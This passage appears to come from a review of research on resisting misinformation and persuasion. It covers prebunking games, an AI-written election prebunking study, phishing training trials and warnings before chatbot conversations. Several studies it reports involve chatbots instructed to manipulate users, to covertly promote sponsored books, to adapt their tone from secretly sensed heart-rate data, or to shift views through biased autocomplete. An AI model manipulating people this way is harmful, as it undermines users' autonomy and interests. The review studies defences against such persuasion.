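People who remembered more of the lesson were better at resisting misinformation later. Motivation to resist also mattered, but less, and boosters did not reliably increase it. Attentive people may both remember more and judge better, so the link between memory and resistance doesn't prove on its own that remembering the lesson helps, but the success of the video reminder makes that more likely. The reminder's success also suggests that reminding people what to look for will do more good than repeatedly warning them about manipulation.

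Tests can also act as boosters. Leder and colleagues note that rating headlines straight after the game gives players practice, which strengthens their memory of the game. In an earlier study of Bad News, the effect lasted only if researchers kept testing people. Outside a study, nobody asks players to rate headlines every few weeks, so research with repeated tests may overstate how long the benefit lasts.

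In the Instagram poll, the gap between the groups was as large after five months as at the start, which seems to contradict the evidence that effects fade quickly. But the researchers could not tell whether the same people answered both polls, and those who answered the second may have been the most interested in the subject.

### Voters who learned from an AI

Prebunking can also come from a chatbot. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested prebunking material that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and delivered to American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Each of the 5,432 participants was assigned one of two claims, either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that voter registers were full of dead and impossibly old people.

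About nine in ten participants talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. The chatbot followed a script. It raised a rumour, gave the evidence against it, asked for the voter's reaction and answered questions before going on to the next rumour. A control group had a similar conversation or read a similar article on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours, and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

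In the control group, agreement rose by about 0.19 points after people read the articles. Among those who had received the prebunking, it fell by about 0.13 points. The overall effect of the prebunking was 0.32 points, and it appeared among Democrats, independents and Republicans. When the researchers recontacted 4,385 of the participants shortly after the election, the effect was 0.20 points.

The prebunking also reduced belief in the rumours on the other topic, which participants had not discussed. This effect was larger, at 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 after the election. This may be because participants had just read two articles promoting the rumours on their own topic and none promoting the others. Linegar and colleagues take the result as a sign of broader resistance to election misinformation.

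Another explanation is that people became more inclined to dismiss any complaint about elections. All the rumours they rated were false claims that something was wrong with the voting system. To test whether people could tell true claims from false ones, the researchers would also have needed a true report of an election problem, such as an officially confirmed counting error. Treated voters did become slightly more confident that the national vote would be accurate, by 0.16 points, but this effect was no longer reliable after the election. By then, Republicans' confidence had risen sharply because their candidate had won.

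The chatbot reduced belief in rumours about as much as the article did, but only 624 people were assigned to the article, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, by contrast, conversation was much more persuasive than a single message. The results may differ because the script gave the chatbot and the article the same core information, whereas an AI arguing freely can keep adding new claims.

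These voters accepted some of what a chatbot told them and then read two fixed articles of misinformation, so they did not learn to resist AI. The researchers also knew in advance which rumours participants would read, and could give the chatbot answers to them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a candidate does not know which false claims it might make, so nobody can prepare a specific reply to each one.

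### Practising arguments with a chatbot

*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that came closer to teaching people to argue with AI. The researchers built a website called MindFort, where a chatbot named Forty states a misconception, such as that daily brushing damages the teeth, and asks the user to disprove it.

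In one conversation, a participant replied that the damage would depend on the toothpaste. Forty asked how they could check which toothpastes were abrasive, and the participant reported back that some whitening ingredients can harm enamel. Forty praised the participant's research and added that regular brushing was still important. Forty generally left users to find the evidence themselves, to give them practice in counterarguing.

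Each of the 61 participants worked through four topics. They talked to Forty about one, read an essay supporting the true belief about another, researched and wrote their own refutations for a third, and had no preparation for the fourth. They then read a persuasive but misleading essay on each topic and rated their certainty about the true belief on the 15-point scale McGuire used.

| Preparation | Average fall in certainty after the misleading essay |
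|---|---|
| None | 2.18 points |
| Reading a supporting essay | 1.80 points |
| Writing refutations | 1.62 points |
| Talking to Forty | 0.50 points |

Forty looks much better than the other conditions in this table, but the statistical evidence is mixed. Its advantage over no preparation was statistically significant when the researchers compared only those two conditions. Its advantages over reading and writing were significant only after the researchers adjusted for how far each person's certainty had fallen without preparation. The differences were not significant in a test of all four conditions together, or in a model that allowed for differences between people and topics. That model put Forty's advantage over no preparation at only 0.32 points and the supporting essay's at 0.45.

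The researchers removed outlying scores before comparing the averages, which may explain part of this disagreement. If most people's certainty barely fell after they talked to Forty, the few whose certainty fell sharply could count as outliers. From the start of the lesson to the end, certainty fell by 1.35 points with Forty and by 0.54 with the supporting essay, which reverses their order in the table. The misleading essay came straight after the preparation, so the experiment did not measure how long any benefit lasts.

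Tomaino found that people are reluctant to argue with an AI, a problem that MindFort addresses and the games and videos do not. Forty invited and rewarded objections, and participants typically disagreed with its misconceptions. Such practice might make people more willing to challenge other chatbots.

But Forty was easy to argue against because it was instructed to help users build their case. One participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". A chatbot instructed to win the argument would answer the point about toothpaste with another study or a new worry about gums, which the misleading essay could not do either. To find out whether the practice helps against persuasive AI, researchers could replace the essay with a second chatbot instructed to change people's minds.

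## Phishing training in a hospital system

People who played Bad News or argued with Forty knew they were in a study. Employers often test anti-fraud training under harder conditions, when staff don't know they are being tested. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations of phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving up information, and employees who click fail the test.

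People who know they are being tested on deception are already looking for it, so a test has to be unannounced to measure whether they think to look as well as whether they can spot it. The disguised business case in Paris was unannounced, but each student took it only once, in a classroom. Phishing researchers have run unannounced tests on tens of thousands of people at work, often for months.

### Eight months of fake emails

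*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly tests of 19,789 employees, including doctors, nurses and office workers, at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The employees knew that the organisation sent fake phishing emails but not when to expect them.

The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an ordinary error message that did not mention phishing. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page straight away. One group's page gave general tips, and another's took them through questions about an example email. The remaining two groups had versions of these pages that used the email they had just fallen for.

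On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group (about 12 per cent compared with 14). The difference was statistically significant, but click rates depended far more on which email was sent than on whether people had been trained. The table shows six of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked |
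|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The 1.7-point difference probably understates the training page's effect on those who saw it. Employees saw the page only after clicking on a fake email, so the training groups included many people who had not yet had any training. Only about a tenth of employees had clicked after the first month, but by the eighth, 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. Avoiding one fake email was therefore weak evidence that someone did not need training.

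### Ten seconds of training

More than half of all visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and between 37 and 51 per cent, depending on the version, lasted zero seconds. People clicked the button to confirm they had finished on only 24 per cent of visits. Boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain this, since people were about as likely to finish on later visits as on their first.

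Ho and colleagues found that people who completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than people who were offered one but did not finish it. Completing a static page was not linked to lower odds. The researchers take this as some evidence that the interactive lesson taught people something. If the difference arose only because conscientious people tend both to finish training and to click less, those who finished the static page should have clicked less too.

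But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson and only had to scroll to a button to finish the static page, so those who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with. Comparing everyone assigned to each type of page, whether or not they finished, avoids this problem. The interactive and static groups then both clicked about 12 per cent of the time. If the interactive lesson does work, too few people finished it to noticeably change the group's click rate.

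### The compulsory annual course

All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes mostly about phishing and similar tricks. The course was separate from the page they saw after a mistake, and they could not just close the course and move on.

Because everyone had to take the course, Ho and colleagues could not compare trained with untrained staff, so they compared employees by how recently they had taken it. Those who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier, even after the researchers adjusted for which emails people had received.

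This result could mean either that the course did nothing or that its benefit never faded. A permanent benefit is unlikely, because earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review found that people's scores on security quizzes fell back within months. The comparison is evidence against the idea that a yearly refresher makes people noticeably safer for a while.

### Why other studies disagree

Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the effectiveness of phishing training a "hotly-debated topic". Two other large randomised trials found no benefit overall.

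| Trial | When people had the training | Clicked, with training | Clicked, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego Health | After a mistake | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Swiss company | After a mistake | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| US financial technology company | Before the test | 10.5% | 9.8% |

The Swiss figures come from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). The researchers sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half the employees saw a training page if they entered their password or took some other dangerous step, and this half went on to click more than the other half. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire,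 so this explanation is tentative.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can't skip the lesson. At a financial company, 12,049 employees completed compulsory training, either a video lecture with a quiz or the same lecture followed by interactive exercises. Each then received one fake phishing email within three months. Neither version reliably reduced clicks or led more people to report the email. The control group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but spending too little time on the training page cannot fully explain the weak results elsewhere.

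Attention may matter more than knowledge. In a second study at a Swiss company, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. This time, training seemed to help. Among employees who entered login details at least once, 7.9 per cent of the control group (about ten people) did so all three times, compared with 0.7 per cent (one person) of those who saw a training page.

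Another group saw no training page. After a first mistake, they received an email, copied to their manager, warning that a second would mean compulsory training. They did at least as well as the group with the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from being reminded about phishing, although the threat may also have contributed. Interviews with 25 employees suggested that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Most had not read the page. The few who did read it said they already knew its advice, although they had fallen for all three emails. One employee described seeing an email, seeing a link and clicking as "just my way of working".

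If the benefit comes from reminders, the timing of the tests could explain some of the disagreement. Employees received a fake email about every two weeks in the six-week study, but the gap averaged nearly two months in the 15-month study. The effect of a reminder may have worn off by then.

Some of the studies that reported clear benefits had no control group. Ho and colleagues cite two in which employees clicked less as a programme went on, but the later emails may have been easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, a programme that began with the vacation email and ended with the Outlook email would have seemed to cut clicks by 94 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

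Other positive results come from laboratories, where volunteers expect to judge emails, may spend 15 minutes on the training and are usually tested soon afterwards. The announcement is therefore only one of several reasons they might do better. Measuring its effect would require randomly assigning people to announced and unannounced tests, which none of these trials did. Researchers at Leiden University combined 69 studies in 2024 and found that training improved knowledge and attitudes, while changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally", as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

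The review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one encouraging exception, a 2017 field test by Jensen and colleagues with 355 people. Mindfulness training, which taught people to pause and consider a message before acting on it, worked better than teaching rules for spotting phishing or giving no training. A habit of pausing applies to any email, much as the habit of adding a little to one's first guess applied to any shape in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment.

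### When the spelling is perfect

Phishing courses have long taught people to look for spelling mistakes, bad grammar and clumsy formatting. AI can write without these faults, so their absence is now only weak evidence that an email is genuine. *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* describes two experiments in which people clicked on AI-written phishing emails, 30 to 44 per cent of the time in one and 54 per cent in the other. These rates show that AI-written phishing can fool many people, but they are not comparable with those in the hospital system because the emails and settings differed.

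Cues in a message's content are less reliable than courses suggest. Courses usually present a deadline as a warning sign. When participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) explained their reactions to phishing emails, 52 per cent of the comments that judged urgency or pressure counted it in the email's favour, and the rest treated it as suspicious. Offers of rewards and requests for favours also added to an email's credibility more often than they raised doubts.

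Teaching people to count warning signs can also make them reject genuine messages. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a test in which 30 people learned nine signs of phishing and then sorted emails, knowing that some were fake. Spelling and grammar errors were among the nine signs, but the realistic fakes rarely contained them. Phishing emails with more warning signs were easier to identify, but legitimate emails with more signs were also easier to mistake for phishing. The large workplace trials did not measure this effect because they counted clicks only on fake emails, so an employee who ignored every email would have had a perfect score.

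People who have just fallen for a trick do not seem to get especially good at spotting it again. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but repeat clicking was also more likely when the two emails used similar persuasive cues. If the training page had taught people to recognise those cues, repeat clicking should have been less likely when the emails were similar.

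Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email, and much less common after pages that explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails. The university did not assign these page designs at random, and each came with a different fake email, so the emails could account for some of the difference.

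It is unclear whether training helps against well-written phishing. Rozema and Davis found signs that it might reduce clicks on the hardest emails, which had few visible flaws and fitted the recipient's work. But this estimate depends on the part of their small control group that received hard emails, and training appeared to increase clicks on easy ones. Checks that do not depend on the writing, such as looking at where a link leads or telephoning the supposed sender, should be more reliable against polished emails.

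### From a click to a conversation

Employees who could recite the rules still clicked because they were busy and not thinking about phishing. Similarly, someone asking a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy is focused on the purchase, and may never apply a lesson about hidden motives even if they could explain it.

A conversation with an AI gives people more chance to remember their training than a phishing email does. Clicking a link takes seconds, while a user can stop halfway through a dialogue, ask for the other side of the argument or look something up. Training that fails in a crowded inbox might therefore work better against persuasive AI. But the extra time helps only if people use it to question what they are told, and many people who talked to a manipulative adviser in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues still chose a harmful option.

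Defending against phishing also differs from defending against a persuasive chatbot. A phishing email usually depends on a lie about who sent it, so one successful check of the source can show whether to trust it. The same check can work for a dubious website, but not for a chatbot. Employees should also resist every phishing email, whereas a chatbot's advice is often worth following.

Organisations also have defences against phishing that do not require everyone to be vigilant. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues found that a short warning at the top of a fake email cut clicks by almost two-thirds, far more than any training page did. The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and employees kept reporting throughout the study. Because a phishing campaign often sends much the same email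 to many people, one person's report can protect colleagues who would have clicked. A chatbot, however, can give each user a different argument in private, so a user who spots a misleading claim may have no way to warn others about what they will hear.

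## Warnings before political and shopping conversations

The banner that cut phishing clicks by almost two-thirds at the Swiss company appeared on the email itself, so employees did not have to remember anything when deciding what to do. Researchers have tried similar warnings with persuasive AI, telling people just before or during a conversation that the AI may be trying to influence them.

A warning like this requires much less of people than a course does. They don't have to remember a lesson from months ago or notice that it applies, because the warning provides the cue that Kahneman said the world does not. If people can't resist a chatbot minutes after a warning, a course they took last year is unlikely to protect them just by making them more alert. A course could still help by teaching them what to do once they are alert.

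### From warning to objection

Psychologists have studied forewarning since at least 1961. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the experiments in two meta-analyses, one of opinions measured between the warning and the message, and one of opinions measured after the message. The analyses included only warnings that came within 15 minutes of the message.

After the message arrived, people who had been warned resisted it more than people who had not. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 such studies found a correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Before the message arrived, people who had been warned hardened their views if the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences for them. On less important topics, they moved towards the position they expected to hear, presumably because agreeing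 in advance feels less gullible than giving in later.

Wood and Quinn discuss two ways a warning could produce resistance. One is counterarguing. In experiments such as Petty and Cacioppo's in 1977, people who expected an attack on their view of an important topic began thinking of objections, and of reasons for their own view, before hearing the attack. The other is a reaction that needs little thought. People who learn a message is meant to change their minds may feel it threatens their freedom to think as they like, and reject it regardless of its content.

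Neither process makes people better judges of evidence. Wood and Quinn call the first one biased because people put on guard look for reasons to keep their existing view. As with inoculation, that view may be mistaken.

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had ignored what people learn from experience about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Consumers use this knowledge to judge both the product and the person selling it. Most people know to expect a sales pitch when a stranger on the telephone greets them like an old friend, but they have had much less practice with chatbots that sell things.

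A warning about AI is meant to make up for this lack of experience. If it works as the theory predicts, people recognise that the AI has an aim, look for objections to what it tells them, and are less influenced.

### Half the influence, or two points

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In less than 60 words, it explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

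In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which relied on facts with some and emotional appeals with others. The researchers averaged each person's answers to five questions. In one question, people chose between two charities that might receive $100, one opposed to gentrification and the other in favour of zoning reform. In the second experiment, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some saw the general warning, and others also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue for.

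The AI argued against each participant's initial view. If a participant was near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose the AI's side at random. Participants gave their opinions again right after the conversation.

| Comparison with people who saw no warning | Change in the AI's influence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | −1.8 points | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Political questions, general warning | −3.2 points | −6.5 to 0.0 |
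| Political questions, general warning plus the AI's side | −3.5 points | −6.9 to −0.1 |
| Both experiments, pooled in points | −2.1 points | −3.4 to −0.7 |
| Both experiments, pooled as percentages | −48% | −60% to −37% |

Telling people which side the AI was on made no detectable difference. This fits the older theory, since people can tell which side an AI is on once it starts arguing. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

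Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each of 32 comparisons, such as the general warning on the death penalty, and then pooled the percentages. The pooled percentage can therefore be half even though 2.1 points is only a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average.

| Topic | Shift without warning | Shift with warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent |
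|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B | 15 | 12 | 3 | 20% |
| Average | 9 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 40% |

The average reduction is 40 per cent, although 2.4 is only 27 per cent of 9. Both figures are correct. Averaging the percentages gives a large proportional drop on topic A as much weight as a small one on topic B, even though people barely moved on topic A to begin with. The real analysis also gave more weight to more precise estimates, and converting points to percentages changes which estimates are the most precise. Neither pooled result can therefore be calculated from the other.

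The percentage is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group. If the people without a warning happened to move a lot on one topic, the warning would look more effective there, and that topic's percentage would look more precise and count for more in the average. The pooled figure may therefore be too high.

Another feature of the design has the opposite effect, making the percentage reduction look smaller than it is. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Because the AI usually argued against their first answer, this drift looks like persuasion, but a warning cannot prevent it. The result in points avoids both problems, so it is the better guide to how much the warning changed people's answers.

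### What the immediate test leaves open

Everyone read the warning just before the conversation and answered the questions just after it. Orchinik and Rand did not test transfer over time, such as whether someone who reads the warning on Monday is harder to persuade on Friday. Outside an experiment, someone also has to show the warning, and a company that has told its chatbot to steer customers has little reason to do so.

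People who have just read that AI can manipulate them may guess that the researchers hope they will resist, and so report less change than they feel. The donation question offers some protection against this because money depended on the answer, but it made up only a fifth of the score in one experiment, and Orchinik and Rand do not report it separately. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, naming the AI's side might have had a larger effect, because it told them which way not to move. The lack of a clearly larger effect is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the comparison was imprecise.

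The warning did not noticeably reduce trust in AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100 more among people who saw the warning than among those who did not. This difference could be due to chance, and the data are hard to reconcile with an extra drop of more than about 2.4 points. This is reassuring, but people can trust AI in general and still reject a good argument from the chatbot they are using. Most of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments could not show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones. Orchinik and Rand say this still needs testing.

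### When the AI is right

A study that used a different warning suggests that people may resist good arguments too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed to be persuasive but truthful, tried in three exchanges to talk each participant out of such a belief.

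Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that also described donations and public statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read an even-handed notice that AI can be biased despite its makers' efforts, and the control group read nothing.

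On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 with the milder partisan warning and 0.86 with the stronger one. The milder warning therefore reduced the correction by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34.4 per cent of the control group abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who saw the stronger warning.

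Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the even-handed notice did. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, however, naming the AI's side had no detectable effect beyond that of a general warning. The two results are compatible because that general warning already mentioned deliberate manipulation, whereas the even-handed notice described only accidental bias. People may need a reason to suspect a motive before they resist.

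DiGiuseppe and Robison also had an LLM compare pairs of conversation transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were not detectably more dismissive. This is the best evidence that warnings about AI lead to counterarguing, and it suggests that a warning can overcome some of the reluctance to argue with machines that Tomaino found. It does not prove that arguing protected people's beliefs, since the warning could have separately increased arguing and protected beliefs.

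These participants used their objections to defend beliefs that were probably wrong. Afterward, they also trusted AI chatbots slightly less, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand's warning is less hostile than an accusation of party bias, so it might weaken the influence of accurate advice less, but they did not test this.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored adviser

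Warnings looked less promising in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored.

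Participants in one group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books. Afterwards, everyone could keep their book or take a dollar instead. They made this choice again after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book after the explanation |
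|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points |

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, but this difference could be due to chance. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Salvi and colleagues also ran the two groups in separate studies, the one without a warning in January and the one with a warning in February, so any difference between the people who signed up each time could have affected the result.

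Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The warning nearly doubled the score, to 35 per cent, but that is low for people who could see labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have noticed the promotion but not considered it bias, because it was done openly.

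The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when the chatbot had expressed doubts about the others or described them briefly and flatly. A label on a sponsored book does not alert people to how the chatbot describes the other books. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

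Before the explanation, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book, with no reliable differences between groups. After it, the share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. People who had seen the warning and labels changed their minds as often as those who had not, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

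Most people stood by their choice, though, and they may have been right to. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. A reader who noticed the label and still chose the book because it sounded good had not made a mistake. But in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative advisers pushed options that would have harmed the user.

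### Labels on messages and suggestions

Some proposed laws would require a simpler notice that an AI wrote the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

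The messages increased support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but it did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded them. The estimated difference from having no label was 0.1 points, with an interval from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. Halving the effect would have required a reduction of nearly 5 points, so this experiment rules out a large benefit, at least for this kind of label. Describing the AI as an expert may have made the messages more credible and offset some suspicion.

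Other studies have found that people think less of text when they know an AI wrote it, but this doesn't always change what they do with it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

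An AI can also influence people without presenting an argument for them to judge. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty. Some of them received suggestions from a biased AI for finishing their sentences. Their views ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote without it, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward its position. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

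The researchers expected a warning to help, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. They told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views. Writers may not notice that there is anything to argue against while they are putting their own opinion into words. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, and this habit would be worth testing as an alternative to warnings.

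*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that again separates what people think of a persuader from how much it persuades them. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt its tone. After the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

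Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. After the disclosure, that advantage shrank to 0.33 points, and ratings fell overall. But participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's about as much as before. One participant knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could have affected the ratings. With so few people, the experiment could also easily have missed a change in influence.

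### Why a warning might work in one place and fail in another

The experiments differ in what people learned about the AI and in what they were doing when they met it.

| Study | What people learned | What they were doing | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt AI to persuade and to select facts | Defending a political view | About 2 points less movement |
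| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Defending an economic belief | 23 to 28% less movement |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some of the books | Looking for a book | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, not reliable |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Reading about a little-discussed policy | None detected |
| Research described by Science News | The suggestions could be biased or mistaken | Writing down their own view | None detected |
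| Wei and colleagues | The chatbot reads heart rate and pupil size | Defending an opinion | None detected, with 24 people |

Chance explains part of the apparent conflict. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, persuasion increased sponsored choices by 34.4 points without the warning and 28.7 with it, a reduction of about a sixth. If the warning had halved this effect, sponsored choices would have dropped by about 17 points, and an experiment of that size would almost certainly have detected it. A 28 per cent reduction, like the one for economic beliefs, would have been a drop of just under 10 points, about the smallest difference Salvi and colleagues planned to detect. Their result is therefore evidence against a reduction of half, but not against a smaller one.

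Attitudes might also be easier to protect than choices, since people can simply report an unchanged opinion, while a shopper has to pick something. That can't be the whole explanation, because notices had no detectable effect in the experiments on labelled messages and suggested sentences, which also measured attitudes.

The wording of the notice probably matters more. "An AI wrote this" gives readers no reason to think anyone is trying to mislead them, and "Sponsored" identifies a product without explaining how the chatbot will talk about the alternatives. DiGiuseppe and Robison provide the only direct comparison. They assigned different notices at random, and those that suggested a partisan slant worked better than the vague one. But wording cannot explain everything either, because telling people that the suggested sentences were biased did not help them.

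Most of the results fit the idea that warnings help when the AI opposes the user. In both studies where warnings reduced persuasion, the AI usually attacked something the person already believed. This gave people a position to defend, which is when older research suggests warnings work best. The book buyers had no position to defend and had come for a recommendation. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. The essay writers may have had firm views, but the AI was finishing their sentences instead of contradicting them. Wei and colleagues' chatbot did argue against people, but their experiment was too small to provide strong evidence either way.

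This pattern comes from comparing studies that also differed in their models, tasks and warnings, and nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning to people who ask a chatbot how they should vote and to people whose voting plans the chatbot argues against. If the explanation is right, a warning would help least when someone has asked for advice and likes the answer. Examples are people using a chatbot that flatters them and the student who already believed that the supplement was working.

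## Lessons in how AI works, and professionals who check its answers

A warning helps only if people see it at the right moment, but they could apply a lesson in how AI works to any conversation. That includes conversations where they ask for advice, in which warnings seemed to help least. Someone who knows how developers train a chatbot might be less impressed by its confidence or friendly manner. Several recent studies measured how people behaved after such lessons.

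### Playing a language model in training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which people play an LLM going through three stages of training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The player sees several possible continuations with their probabilities and picks one. A good choice lowers a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Other examples in this stage show how a model can pick up gender stereotypes and manipulative language from its training text.

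In the second stage, the model learns to imitate sample answers. One sample suggests that New York was once considered the US capital. The player must then name New York as the capital to succeed, which shows how faulty examples lead a model to give false answers. In another task, the player produces a persuasive message about losing weight.

The third stage rewards the model for answers that people prefer. The player picks the higher-ranked of two replies and sees that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests, but also to make emotional appeals tailored to the listener.

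A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI in one of three randomly assigned scenarios. In two of them, people had an imaginary $100. In one, the AI asked them to donate to Save the Children, and in the other, it had instructions to manipulate them into handing over money for no particular cause. In the third, the AI helped people book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels, sometimes above their budget. The final sample was 274 American adults.

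| Scenario | What counted as persuasion | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | Any donation | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
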